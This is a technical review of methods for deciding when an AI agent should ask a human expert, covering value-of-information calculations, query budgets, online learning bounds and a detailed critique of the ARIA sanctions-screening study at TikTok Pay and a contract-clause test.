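Suppose an agent is 80 percent sure that a customer does not match a watchlist entry. An error costs 100 and a question costs 15. Acting alone has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20, while asking an expert who is always right costs 15. Asking therefore saves 5 on average, even though the expert confirms the agent's view four times out of five. At these costs, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 85 percent sure. If an error cost 1,000, that threshold would rise to 98.5 percent, so a confidence threshold that suits one task may be badly wrong for another.

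In general, the agent has a belief b(θ) about the true state θ, and an action a has utility U(θ, a). The value of acting now is

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

and the value of a question q is

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

where the sum runs over the possible answers y, and b_y is the belief after answer y. In the example, V(b) is −20 and a perfect answer raises it to 0, so the question is worth 20 and costs 15. A question is worth nothing if every possible answer would lead to the same action, however uncertain the agent is. Uncertainty sampling ignores this.

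Reusing the answer can save far more than the first saving of 5. Suppose the same doubt, about how surnames shorten, will come up in ten later cases. One reusable answer costs 15 and settles all eleven cases. Without reuse, the agent would do best to ask every time, at a total cost of 165, so reuse saves 150. Reuse can also justify a question that would not be worth asking for one case. An agent that is 95 percent sure expects to lose only 5 on a case, so asking about that case alone would waste 10. Over eleven such cases it expects to lose 55, so one reusable answer saves 40.

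### From a budget to a price

Under a hard budget, the agent may have to skip questions that are worth more than they cost. Let v be the expected saving from asking about a case, before paying for the question. With N cases and B questions, the best rule is to ask whenever v exceeds a price λ, chosen so that the expected number of questions equals the budget:

N × P(v > λ) = B

Suppose there are 1,000 cases, each error causes a loss of 100, and the agent's chance of error is spread evenly between 0 and 50 percent. The expected loss that asking avoids is then spread evenly between 0 and 50. With 100 questions, the agent should ask about the tenth of cases where asking avoids the most loss. That puts the threshold at 45, so the agent asks only when it is less than 55 percent sure. The threshold falls to 40 with 200 questions and to 25 with 500.

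A short proof shows that no other rule does better. Let a\* be 1 when the price rule asks and 0 when it does not, and let a be the same for any rival rule. In every case, (a − a\*)(v − λ) ≤ 0, because the rival can add only questions worth at most λ and drop only questions worth more. Averaging over cases gives

E[av] − E[a\*v] ≤ λ(E[a] − E[a\*])

If the rival asks no more questions than the price rule, the right-hand side is at most zero, so the rival saves no more. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) use the same argument in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* for the reverse problem, in which the agent asks as rarely as possible while limiting how often it misses useful help.

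The price is also the marginal return on the budget, which is the amount one more question would save. In the example, the first 100 questions save 47.5 each on average and the next 100 save 42.5, while a question at the boundary between the two groups saves 45. If each question also has a direct cost of 15, only 700 of the 1,000 cases are worth asking about, so raising the budget above 700 has no benefit.

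This price keeps the agent within budget only on average. In nearly half of all such streams, the saving will exceed a price of 45 in more than 100 cases, so an agent with a strict limit has to raise the price if it is using up its questions too fast. The proof also treats each saving as fixed, but a reusable answer lowers the value of asking about similar cases later, so the agent has to recalculate the savings after each answer.

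### Letting a language model estimate the value

To use the rule, an agent needs probabilities for states of the world and for answers it has not yet received. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gets both from the language model itself. The model assigns probabilities to a list of candidate states, such as 15 possible diseases. For each candidate question, it predicts how the user would answer in each state, then revises the state probabilities under each possible answer. The agent asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most, and acts when no question is worth its cost. All questions are yes-or-no or multiple choice, which keeps the calculation manageable.

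Dong and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks:

- guessing one of 100 animals, worth 1 point;
- diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real doctor-patient chats, worth 10 points;
- predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, given five earlier choices;
- shopping online from requests with details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt".

They compared the rule with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. At the same cost per question, the rule had the model keep asking about diseases after the confidence threshold would have stopped it, because a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly identifying an animal.

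The table shows the average reward for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and disease tasks together.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

The rule lost at the two highest costs, and at 0.20 it did worse than never asking. If the model's probabilities were accurate, the rule could not do worse than never asking on average, because the agent asks only when it expects to gain. The model probably overestimated how informative the answers would be. Dong and colleagues found its probabilities reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where mistakes about the value of a question do more harm.

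The rule is also applied one question at a time, so it can undervalue a question that becomes useful only after a second one. It also leaves out the benefit to later users, so an agent that keeps its answers in a knowledge store should ask more often than the rule implies.

### Calling the expert for unfamiliar cases

*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos et al., 2025) uses geometry instead of probabilities. A language model turns each case into an embedding, a list of d numbers that gives the case a position in d-dimensional space, with similar texts close together. Each of the N labels has its own region of this space. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. If an expert has labelled three customer questions "refund", any question whose embedding lies inside the triangle they form must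 also be "refund".

For each label, the agent keeps the convex hull (the smallest enclosing convex shape) of the cases the expert has given that label. If a new case falls inside a hull, the agent uses that hull's label. Otherwise, it asks the expert and extends the hull for the label it receives. The agent gets no feedback on its guesses, so it learns only from the expert's answers.

The method never gives a wrong label, so its regret compared with someone who already knows every label is the number of calls times the cost of a call. In one dimension, the expected number of calls over T cases is at most

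2N log(T + 1)

For two labels, this gives about 28 calls in the first 1,000 cases and 55 in the first million. If the cases are evenly spread, the chance that case t requires a call is roughly 2N/t, which falls from about 4 percent at the hundredth case to 0.4 percent at the thousandth. Réveillard and colleagues prove that any algorithm's worst-case regret grows at least as fast as log T, so in one dimension the method is optimal up to a constant factor.

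In d dimensions, the regret is of order (log T)ᵈ, and the chance of a call falls as (log t)ᵈ⁻¹/t. Most text embeddings lie on the surface of a sphere, where the exponent of the logarithm is one lower in both formulas. The bound assumes that cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, whose density is neither zero nor unlimited anywhere in the space. The regions must also have flat sides and stay fixed, so the guarantee would no longer hold if company policy changed. If an opponent chose the cases, regret could grow in proportion to T.

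The larger problem is that the hulls cover almost nothing until the number of cases is exponential in the dimension d. For ten dimensions, e¹⁰ is about 22,000 cases, which a busy support desk might handle. But the embeddings in the experiments had between 784 and 4,096 dimensions, and no company will ever see e⁷⁸⁴ cases. With such embeddings, the method would call the expert for almost every case.

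Réveillard and colleagues offer another method for T ≤ eᵈ. The agent asks the expert about every case until it can estimate the centre of each label's cases well, then gives each new case the label of the nearest centre and never asks again. If the labels are equally common, its regret is proportional to N log N and does not grow with T in this range. This bound requires tight, widely separated clusters, with a squared distance between centres of at least 80σ²d, where σ measures the spread within a cluster.

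A compromise is for the agent to guess when the distance from a case to the nearest hull is at most τ times the distance to the next nearest. With τ = 0 this is the cautious method, and with τ = 1 the agent stops asking once it has an example of every label. On Quora questions sorted into 1,103 groups, the compromise had lower regret than the nearest-centre method and two older methods. But it has no regret bound, and the comparison used whichever τ in a range performed best, which an agent would not know in advance.

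### Noisy scores for past cases

The expert's verdicts in that model are exact, so one call can settle a region permanently. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies noisy feedback. Its "experts" are K language models, and an agent sends each of T prompts to one of them. A person or a stronger model can score responses at most m times. The agent may request a score for an earlier prompt, but that score can only help with later prompts.

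The agent requests feedback at regular intervals, about once every T/m prompts. It chooses the past prompt that adds most to what it knows, which is usually one unlike those already scored. (Formally, it maximises the determinant of a matrix built from the embeddings of the scored prompts.) If each request reveals how all K models would have scored, the regret is at most of order

dT/√m

leaving out logarithmic factors. If it reveals the score of only the model that responded, the limit is √K times larger. With scores for all the models, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of T√(d/m), so the dependence on m is the best possible.

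The guarantee bounds the regret, which is the total shortfall in response quality. It assumes that the expected score is a linear function of the embedding and that errors in the scores average out to zero. The bound on the average regret per prompt falls as 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many scores. In a test with 60,000 prompts and six models, Wei and colleagues raised the number of requests from 1,000 to 20,000, which would lower the bound by a factor of about 4.5. The actual regret fell from 673 to 74 when each request revealed scores for all six models, and from 3,583 to 1,568 when it revealed only one. Choosing past prompts carefully gave a clear benefit only when each request revealed a single score.

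### A threshold that corrects itself

An agent that cannot estimate its own errors cannot calculate what a question is worth. Kiyani and colleagues let it adjust its threshold from experience instead. The company first chooses α, the share of useful help that the agent may miss. If α is 0.2, then among all the cases in which help would have materially improved the output, the agent should act alone in no more than a fifth. For each case:

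1. The agent drafts an output and computes a score between 0 and 1 for how likely help is to improve it.
2. It asks if the score reaches the threshold. Otherwise it still asks with a small probability μ.
3. If it asked and the help improved the output, it adjusts the threshold. It lowers the threshold if the score was below it, and raises it slightly if not.

The random questions are necessary because an agent that acts alone never finds out whether help would have made a difference.

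The guarantee holds for any sequence of cases and any way of computing the score. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of useful help that the agent misses is at most α plus

(1 + 2η/μ)/(ηn) + √(8 log(4/δ)/(μn)) + 4 log(4/δ)/(3μn)

where η sets the size of the adjustments and n is the number of cases in which help would have improved the output. The probability refers only to the agent's own random choices. With μ = 0.1, η = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the extra term is 0.69 for n = 1,000, 0.20 for n = 10,000 and 0.06 for n = 100,000. A company that aimed to miss 20 percent would therefore have a guarantee of only 89 percent after 1,000 such cases. In the experiments, the actual share approached the target for all 12 combinations of task and model.

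The method does not guarantee how many questions the agent will ask. On average, the agent asks about at least a fraction μ of all cases, so with μ = 0.1 the expected number of questions in 10,000 cases is at least 1,000. The method suits a company that fixes the quality it wants and lets the cost vary, but not one with a hard query budget.

A better score reduces the number of questions without changing the guarantee. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when deciding for itself, asked for help on 65 percent of mathematics problems, although help would have corrected a wrong answer on only 4 percent. Scores learned from embeddings led to fewer requests than the models' own decisions in all 12 combinations, with the same target for missed help. The models' raw confidence was unreliable and sometimes led to more requests. The help came from stored records, database queries and another language model, so these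 experiments do not show how the method works with people.

### Several agents and one person

Answering one agent's question also takes time that the expert could spend on another's. Wang and colleagues model several agents, each with one task and one missing piece of information. In each period, an agent can search existing records, do work that doesn't need the missing information, or wait. The expert is available with probability a and answers at most one question per period. Each unfinished task adds a delay cost w per period.

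Searching becomes less promising with each failure. Let p be the initial probability that the information is in the records, and s the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = p s (1 − s)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − s)ᵏ)

The denominator is the probability of k failures in a row. With p = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the first search has a 30 percent chance of success. If each search fails, the chance for the next one falls to 21, 14, 8, 4 and then 2 percent.

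An agent that has finished its other work and is waiting for an answer should keep searching while the person is unavailable, as long as

q(k) × (h + w/a) > c

where h is the cost of the person's time to answer and c is the cost of a search. A successful search saves both the answer and an average wait of 1/a periods. With h = w = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, searching is worthwhile while its chance of success is above 3.3 percent, so the agent stops after five failures.

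When an agent has other work to do, it can be better to ask sooner, because the answer can arrive while the agent works. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, adding one unit of work changes the best first move from searching to asking. The chance that the person has to answer also rises, from 50 to 75 percent. A low number of questions is therefore a poor sign that agents are using a person's time well.

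Wang and colleagues prove that when several questions are waiting, no method of scoring each task and answering the highest-scoring one first is always optimal. In their example, the person is always available, a search costs 0.01, a question costs 0.10, and one search establishes whether the information is in the records.

| Task | Delay cost per period | Chance that the records have the answer |
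|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only A and B, the person should answer A first while B's agent searches. The first period costs 5 in delay, 0.10 for the question and 0.01 for the search. There is a 90 percent chance that B then needs an answer too, at a cost of 1.10, so the expected total is 6.100. If the person answers B first, there is a 25 percent chance that A then needs an answer, at a cost of 4.10, so the expected total is 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.10 = 6.135. When C is added, the expected total is 7.650 with A first and 7.360 with B first. The person should now answer B first, because A's own search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C. A ranking that scores each task separately must put A and B in the same order both times, so it is wrong at least once.

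Finding the best plan for many tasks takes too much computation, but one or two tasks are manageable. Wang and colleagues' pairwise policy calculates the lowest cost Vᵢ for each task with its own person, and Vᵢⱼ for each pair that shares one. The difference is the price of sharing:

Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

Suppose two tasks need an answer that only the person can give, and neither has any other work left. Their delay costs are 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the added delay cost is 2. The policy estimates the total remaining cost as the sum of all the Vᵢ and all the Δᵢⱼ. In each period, it chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated remaining cost.

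The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack information. When no search can succeed, the policy's cost is at most twice the optimum. When searches can still succeed, there is no general limit, and checking an individual case takes about as much computation as finding the best plan.

In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy cost 0.07 percent more than the optimum on average and 1.87 percent more at worst. It cost 18 percent less than always asking in order of urgency, 29 percent less than searching once before asking, and 31 percent less than asking in random order. Most of this gain is possible without coordination, since a policy that treated each task as if it had its own person was only 1.24 percent above the optimum. Coordination matters more when there are more tasks. The pairwise policy's saving over that simpler policy rose from 2.3 percent with four tasks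 to 12.1 percent with 48.

Wang and colleagues also ran the policies with GPT-6.1 agents that chose suppliers, and a script played the person. Every choice was correct, so only the timing of searches and questions affected the cost. When search costs were high and the person was available a quarter of the time, the pairwise policy reduced the total cost by 11 percent compared with the simpler policy, though results varied widely across the ten sets of tasks. When search costs were equally high but the person was always available, the pairwise policy gave no reduction.

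### Wrong answers and richer answers

A small rate of expert error can remove the benefit of asking. In the opening example, if the expert is right 95 percent of the time, wrong answers add an expected loss of 5. This brings the total cost of asking to 20, the same as acting alone. If the expert is right 90 percent of the time, asking costs 5 more than acting alone. The general formula for the value of information can account for such errors, but Réveillard and colleagues and Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct.

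In the hull-based method, a single wrong label can extend one label's hull into another's region. The agent then mislabels new cases there without asking, so it may never discover the error. Wei and colleagues allow for random errors but not for a person who consistently overrates one model. The guarantee from Kiyani and colleagues holds even if the expert is unreliable, but it depends on how the company measures improvement. If the company counts any change to the output as an improvement, harmful advice will lead the agent to ask more often.

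Reusing an answer also concentrates the risk of error. If an agent applies one answer to eleven cases and the expert is right 95 percent of the time, the expected cost is 15 + 0.05 × 1,100 = 70. That is far less than the 220 it can expect to lose by never asking, but there is a 5 percent chance that all eleven cases will be wrong.

The models also fix what an answer contains. The answer is a label in the model by Réveillard and colleagues, a score in Wei and colleagues', a choice from a list in Dong and colleagues', and the missing fact in Wang and colleagues'. Kiyani and colleagues allow any kind of help, but only one kind at a time. None of these agents can choose between requesting a label and spending more of its budget on an explanation.

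To make that choice, an agent needs to assign a value, λ, to each second of the expert's time. In the hypothetical timings given earlier, a label takes 25 seconds and an explanation takes 85, so an explanation is the better choice if it is worth at least 60λ more than a label. If the agent would otherwise request a label for each similar case later on, each label it avoids saves 25λ. The explanation must then replace at least three later labels to make up for the extra 60 seconds, whatever the value of λ.

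## A field study of an agent that questions compliance staff

To choose between asking for a label and asking for an explanation, an agent needs to know how much more the explanation would improve its later verdicts. In a study at TikTok Pay, a payment service, He and colleagues measured this on real cases. Their agent, ARIA (Adaptive Reflective Interactive Agent), worked through 11,846 customer cases in chronological order and asked compliance experts questions.

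### Two measures for rare matches

In each case, a search system has found a possible watchlist hit for a new customer, and a verdict of "match" normally stops the customer from opening an account. Only 156 of the cases were true matches, so a program that always answered "no match" would be right 98.7 percent of the time and catch nobody. He and colleagues therefore report two figures:

- Sensitivity is the share of true matches that the agent identifies as matches.
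- Specificity is the share of non-matches that the agent identifies as non-matches.

Allen and Hatfield (2025) note in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* that a missed match may bring penalties from the sanctions authorities, while a false alarm leads to a manual review and can annoy an innocent customer.

He and colleagues first ran a "static agent", the language model GPT-4o with no access to experts. It found 110 of the 156 matches, a sensitivity of 0.7051. Its specificity was 0.6539, which meant 4,046 false alarms, so fewer than 3 percent of the customers it flagged were real matches.

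### From a first verdict to a question

ARIA handles each case in four steps:

1. It drafts a verdict and gives its reasons.
2. It questions itself about the draft. It asks what evidence supports the verdict, what it has assumed, how well it knows the relevant rules, and how similar cases ended.
3. It rates its confidence as high, moderate or low.
4. If its confidence is moderate or low and some of the budget is left, it asks an expert. Otherwise the draft stands.

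In one of He and colleagues' fictional examples, a customer is named Li Xiaoming and was born on 12 March 1985. The watchlist has a Li Xiao Ming with the same date of birth and no nationality listed. ARIA has a rule that spacing in such names doesn't matter, so it drafts "match". Its self-questioning then reveals that it has no rule for a missing nationality. It rates its confidence as moderate and sends the expert its draft, its reasoning and the specific point of uncertainty.

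The self-questioning thus selects the case and supplies the wording of the question, whereas uncertainty sampling only selects the case. A low confidence score would also have sent Li's case to the expert, but the expert might have replied "match" without teaching the agent anything about nationality.

What ARIA asks for depends on its doubt. In the configuration that He and colleagues describe for a second test, on contracts, low confidence in the verdict leads to a request for a label, and doubt about what a case implies leads to a request for rules. In the customer examples, ARIA usually asks for a verdict and a policy together. The appendix follows three such cases to the end, and in all three the expert agreed with ARIA's draft. In hindsight the verdicts changed nothing, and the benefit lay in the policies that came with them. (Showing the expert a draft may also have made agreement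 more likely.)

Only parts of those replies are reusable. In one example, the customer is Khalid Sheikh Al-Maktoum and the list has "Al Maktum, Khalid S.", with only a year of birth. The expert confirms the match partly from the company's own records on that person, which the agent hasn't seen and which can't help with other customers. The expert also cites a policy that will apply to many later customers. It accepts a year of birth alone for terrorism-financing sanctions if the names match closely.

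The trigger does not depend on how much budget is left or how often an answer would be useful. With no limit, ARIA asked 3,121 questions, about one for every four cases. At that rate it would use up a budget of 50 questions in about the first 190 cases, and a budget of 1,000 in about the first 3,800, a third of the stream. It would probably run out sooner, because an agent with few stored rules has more to ask about. It would then have no questions left for rules that change later.

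### A store with dates and conflicts

ARIA keeps everything it learns in a knowledge store and splits each reply into separate items. For example, when an expert confirms that the fictional Siti Aishah binti Hamid matches the list entry "Aishah Hamid" and remarks that month and year of birth are enough for this category of public figure, ARIA stores the case as a solved example and the remark as a separate rule. Every item has a date of entry, a date of last validation and a status of valid, potentially outdated or superseded.

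Before relying on a new rule, ARIA searches the store for items on the same topic and has the language model compare them. In Siti's case, it finds an older rule that requires an exact date of birth, marks it as superseded and links it to the new one. The expert's reply therefore counts as both an explanation of the verdict and a correction of a stored rule.

Sometimes the comparison is ambiguous. Suppose a stored rule requires an exact match of the Latin spelling of Chinese names, and an expert then allows small variations such as "Zhang" and "Zang" for common names if the dates of birth are identical. This could be a narrow exception or a general relaxation of the rule. ARIA drafts a question about which it is and asks the expert at the next opportunity.

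When a new case x arrives at time t, ARIA scores each stored item k:

Score(k, x, t) = W(k) × exp(−λ(t − t_k)) × R(k, x)

W(k) is a weight for the item's status, t_k is the date of last validation, λ sets how fast items lose value with age, and R(k, x) measures how relevant the item is to the case. The agent reads the highest-scoring items, or all those above a threshold. A superseded item has a weight of zero, and because the three factors are multiplied, the agent never retrieves it, however relevant it looks.

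Multiplying by age also has a drawback, because naming customs hardly go out of date the way policies do. Siti's example includes a rule about Malay patronymics dated 10 November 2024 and a policy dated 15 May 2025. If λ halved an item's score every three months, the naming rule would have lost about three quarters of its score by the time the policy appeared, although Malay naming had not changed. An expert's confirmation could reset the date, but that may take another question.

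### Returns on the first fifty questions and the next three thousand

He and colleagues tested ARIA with budgets of 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 questions, and then with no limit. They compared it with an agent that queried experts about random cases and one that used uncertainty sampling. The table converts their GPT-4o results into case counts. Each cell shows the number of true matches found, out of 156, followed by the number of false alarms among the 11,690 non-matches.

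| Questions | ARIA | Uncertainty sampling | Random querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 125 / 3,330 | 123 / 3,582 | 115 / 3,828 |
| 100 | 130 / 3,012 | 125 / 3,252 | 124 / 3,514 |
| 500 | 135 / 2,560 | 134 / 2,817 | 128 / 3,028 |
| 1,000 | 139 / 2,308 | 136 / 2,510 | 134 / 2,727 |
| 3,121 (no limit) | 147 / 1,386 | not tested | not tested |

ARIA was ahead at every budget, though it found only one to five more matches than uncertainty sampling. Its lead in avoiding false alarms was steadier, with 200 to 260 fewer. The static agent's specificity was 0.6539, while ARIA's was 0.7151, 0.7423, 0.7810 and 0.8026 at the four budgets and 0.8814 without a limit.

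The marginal return fell steeply.

| Increase in budget | Extra matches found | Extra matches per 100 questions | False alarms avoided per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 15 | 30 | 14.3 |
| 50 to 100 | 5 | 10 | 6.4 |
| 100 to 500 | 5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 to 3,121 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The first row probably overstates the experts' contribution, because it compares ARIA with the static agent, which neither asks questions nor interrogates its own drafts. He and colleagues did not run ARIA with a budget of zero. They did test multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers, and it found 119 matches with 3,542 false alarms without any expert. Compared with debate, ARIA with 50 questions found six more matches and raised 212 fewer false alarms. That is still a good improvement, but it is less than half the figure in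 the table for matches and less than a third for false alarms.

The last row shows that a larger budget would not eliminate ARIA's errors. ARIA stopped at 3,121 questions because it was highly confident about everything else, yet it still made 1,395 errors. If the experts' answers settled 3,121 separate cases correctly, all of those errors were among the 8,725 cases that ARIA decided alone, and it was wrong in about 16 percent of them despite its high confidence. ARIA would never discover such errors by itself, but Kiyani and colleagues' method of asking occasional random questions would find some of them.

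Whether the later questions were worth asking depends on how long experts take to answer them. ARIA's average handling time per case was 0.13 minutes with 50 questions and 0.41 minutes with 3,121, compared with 12 minutes for an expert working alone. If ARIA's time includes the experts' replies, and those replies account for the whole increase, each reply took about a minute.

If staff spend 12 minutes checking each customer the agent flags, raising the budget from 500 to 1,000 questions saves about six minutes of checking per extra question, because it reduced the number of flagged customers from 2,695 to 2,447. Raising the budget from 1,000 to 3,121 saves about five minutes per extra question. On these assumptions, even the last questions would save more time than they take, although they led to only one extra match for every 265 questions.

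### What was lost with labels alone

He and colleagues also removed parts of ARIA one at a time, with the budget fixed at 100 questions. In the labels-only version, where experts gave just their verdicts, sensitivity fell from 0.8333 to 0.7949 and specificity from 0.7423 to 0.7139.

| Version, with 100 questions | Matches found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Full ARIA | 130 | 3,012 |
| Without regard to the age of stored items | 130 | 3,108 |
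| Without self-questioning | 127 | 3,134 |
| Without conflict resolution | 125 | 3,357 |
| Labels only | 124 | 3,344 |

Labels alone produced about two thirds of ARIA's improvement over the static agent. Full replies added six matches and removed another 332 false alarms. ARIA did about as well with 50 full replies (125 matches and 3,330 false alarms) as with 100 labels, so one full reply was worth roughly two labels in this study. That advantage would disappear if a full reply took the expert twice as long as a label.

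The value of two labels per reply covers everything an expert might add, taken together. He and colleagues describe queries for explanations and for corrections, but the labels-only version removes both, along with policy updates and answers to clarifying questions. No version received explanations without corrections, or corrections without explanations, so the experiment can't show which of the two is more useful.

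Uncertainty sampling with 100 questions found 125 matches and raised 3,252 false alarms, slightly better on both counts than labels-only ARIA. He and colleagues write that the random-querying agent used "the feedback (e.g., labels)" to update itself, for instance by adding examples to its prompt, and that the uncertainty agent worked in a similar way. It seems more likely that the uncertainty agent received only labels, but the "e.g." means it may also have received explanations. If it received only labels, then ARIA's self-questioning and elaborate store gave it no advantage in learning from labels, and its lead came from the richer replies. If it also received explanations, this simple agent made rather poor use of them.

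Managing explanations mattered about as much as receiving them. Without conflict resolution, ARIA did no better with full replies than with labels. This is surprising because only 100 questions can't have produced many contradictory rules, but a single bad rule can affect hundreds of customers. Ignoring the age of items made little difference. The agent's trigger implies that it asked its 100 questions early in the stream, in which case all its knowledge would have been roughly the same age.

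Two other baselines support the same conclusion. He and colleagues gave one GPT-4o agent a fixed store of rules, explanations and labelled examples from an equivalent set of expert interactions, which it could consult but not revise. With material equivalent to 1,000 questions, it found 130 matches, the same number that ARIA found with 100. They also fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same kind of material. That model found 101 matches without training, 109 after fine-tuning, and 131 when it instead ran inside ARIA with 1,000 questions. With a few hundred expert replies, keeping them in a store that the agent can revise looks much better than training the model on them.

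### Whether the experts' own verdicts count

He and colleagues define sensitivity and specificity without specifying whether cases decided by an expert count as the agent's successes. The worked examples suggest that they do, because each ends with a final output after the expert's guidance.

Most of ARIA's early gain likely came from learning, rather than from the experts' direct corrections or the agent's self-questioning. The static agent made 4,092 errors, and ARIA made 3,038 with a budget of 100 questions. The experts' answers can directly correct at most 100 cases, so at least 954 of the 1,054 avoided errors must come from learning or self-questioning. Removing self-questioning at this budget added only 125 errors.

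At larger budgets, the direct contribution could explain the entire drop in errors. ARIA's errors fell by 256 between 500 and 1,000 questions, and by another 930 between 1,000 and 3,121. Each drop was smaller than the number of extra questions. An agent that learned nothing after its 500th question could have produced the same figures if about half of its later questions concerned cases it would have got wrong. The company would still save time, but the results don't establish that ARIA was still learning after 500 questions.

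### Contract clauses and a simulated expert

He and colleagues ran a second test on public data, the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD), in which lawyers have marked clauses in 510 commercial contracts. ARIA received 13,101 clauses one by one and had to assign each to one of 41 types, such as "indemnity" or "governing law". The labels came from the dataset, and a language model simulated all other expert input.

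| Questions | ARIA | Uncertainty sampling | Random querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.8% | 49.8% | 49.0% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 51.2% | 49.8% |
| 500 | 57.8% | 53.5% | 51.5% |
| 1,000 | 60.7% | 56.0% | 53.4% |
| 2,000 | 63.6% | 57.9% | 54.9% |

The static GPT-4o agent was right 48.7 percent of the time. ARIA's lead was larger here than at TikTok Pay, and it did nearly as well with 500 questions as uncertainty sampling did with 2,000. The first 50 questions added about 5.6 correct clauses each, the next 50 about 8.2, and the final 1,000 only 0.4.

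This test probably did not count the clauses the agent asked about as successes. If it had, an agent that asked about 2,000 different clauses at random and learned nothing would have been right on those 2,000 and on 48.7 percent of the rest, or 56.5 percent overall. Random querying actually scored 54.9 percent, so the clauses could have counted only if the labels made the agent worse. If they didn't count, ARIA's gains on contracts are better evidence of continued learning at large budgets than its gains at TikTok Pay.

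The simulated expert had an easier job than a lawyer. When prompted for an explanation, it was given the clause and its correct type and had to justify that type in two or three sentences, citing phrases from the clause, so it could hardly get the type wrong. A real expert may be mistaken, or may know that a clause is an indemnity without being able to identify the words that make it one.

In another type of query, the agent asked for a summary of the parties' obligations, such as a duty to notify the other side within a certain number of days. Such a summary explains what a clause requires, but it may not help the agent recognise the next clause of the same type. Under the experiment's plan, the expert's interpretation of some clauses would also change during the stream. The score depended only on clause types, so it would not show whether ARIA had learned a new interpretation.

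### One price for every reply

When every query counts as one unit, as He and colleagues suggest, the labels-only comparison at TikTok Pay keeps the number of questions equal but not the time experts spend answering them.

The appendix on the contract test gives the queries different weights: one unit for a label, two for an explanation or the clarification of a conflict, and three for a summary of rules. A budget of 2,000 would then cover 2,000 labels or 1,000 explanations, and ARIA's lead would be more impressive because it would have needed fewer replies. But the appendix reads like a plan. It proposes budgets of 5 or 10 percent of the units needed to label every clause, or about 655 and 1,310 units. The published results use neither budget, so it is unclear whether these weights applied to them.

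### Few matches and single runs

With only 156 true matches, small differences in sensitivity mean little. At the budget of 1,000, ARIA found 89 percent of them, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 83 to 93 percent. Full ARIA found six more matches than the labels-only version. In a standard paired test, that difference is significant at the 5 percent level only if the labels-only version found no match that the full version missed.

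The gap of 332 false alarms is much more reliable, though one lucky question could account for many of them. If errors were independent, a gap that size would be very unlikely to arise by chance, even if the two versions had never raised the same false alarm. But errors in this system aren't independent, because a rule that the agent learns on the first day affects every later customer with that kind of name.

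He and colleagues report a single figure for each budget, with no repeats or margins of error, so it is unclear how much luck affected the results. Repeating the runs would take many more questions, and the reported runs at TikTok Pay already add up to about 10,000. Every method worked through the same cases, so the test at least partly replayed past decisions, and the experts may not have answered each question afresh. The human experts have a sensitivity and specificity of exactly 1.0, which suggests that their verdicts defined the correct answers. If so, an agent that correctly disagreed with a mistaken expert would be marked wrong.

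### Older models and an unwritten rulebook

He and colleagues used GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, both from 2024. A stronger model may already have learned how Spanish or Malay surnames shorten, so it would have less to learn from an expert. But a model's age shouldn't much affect its knowledge of a company's private policies, which are the subject of ARIA's questions in most of the examples.

Even GPT-4o can match records well under other conditions. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested it on public watchlist records that professional analysts had compared. It reached an F1 score of 99.0 percent, a measure that combines the share of true matches found with the share of claimed matches that are correct. Matches made up 77 percent of that dataset, so always answering "match" would have scored 87 percent, and the 99.0 percent isn't comparable with the results from TikTok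 Pay. Still, the contrast suggests that ARIA's starting point of 110 matches resulted less from an inability to compare names than from sparse records and rules that nobody had told the model.

He and colleagues argue that putting every policy into the prompt is impractical, because regulatory texts are ambiguous and sometimes contradict each other. But they did not test an agent given a short written policy from the start, which would be the natural comparison for one that learns by asking.

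*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) reports a test of that kind on 12,200 synthetic customers. Three recent open-weight models received a 291-word policy and no expert help. Among customers who had triggered an alert, they missed between 1.5 and 2.2 percent of the listed people and escalated between 0.4 and 12.5 percent of the innocent ones. ARIA with 1,000 questions missed 11 percent and wrongly flagged 20 percent. Part of the difference comes from the data, because real customers are harder to screen than synthetic ones and Huyut built the correct answers from the policy itself. Even so, a company might gain more from having an expert write one page of guidance before the agent starts than from the agent's first few dozen questions.

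Huyut's models also made errors that no further explanation would have prevented. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash missed 21 listed people, and in 20 of those cases the dates of birth differed slightly. It usually treated the difference as a conflict, although the policy in its prompt expressly allowed for such differences. Another model often judged the name and the date correctly and then cleared the customer anyway. Huyut suggests, but did not test, having an ordinary program compare the dates and the model compare only the names. The same division could work for ARIA, since an expert's rule about birth dates is easy to turn into code that would apply it the same way every time.

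## Experiments with human experts and users

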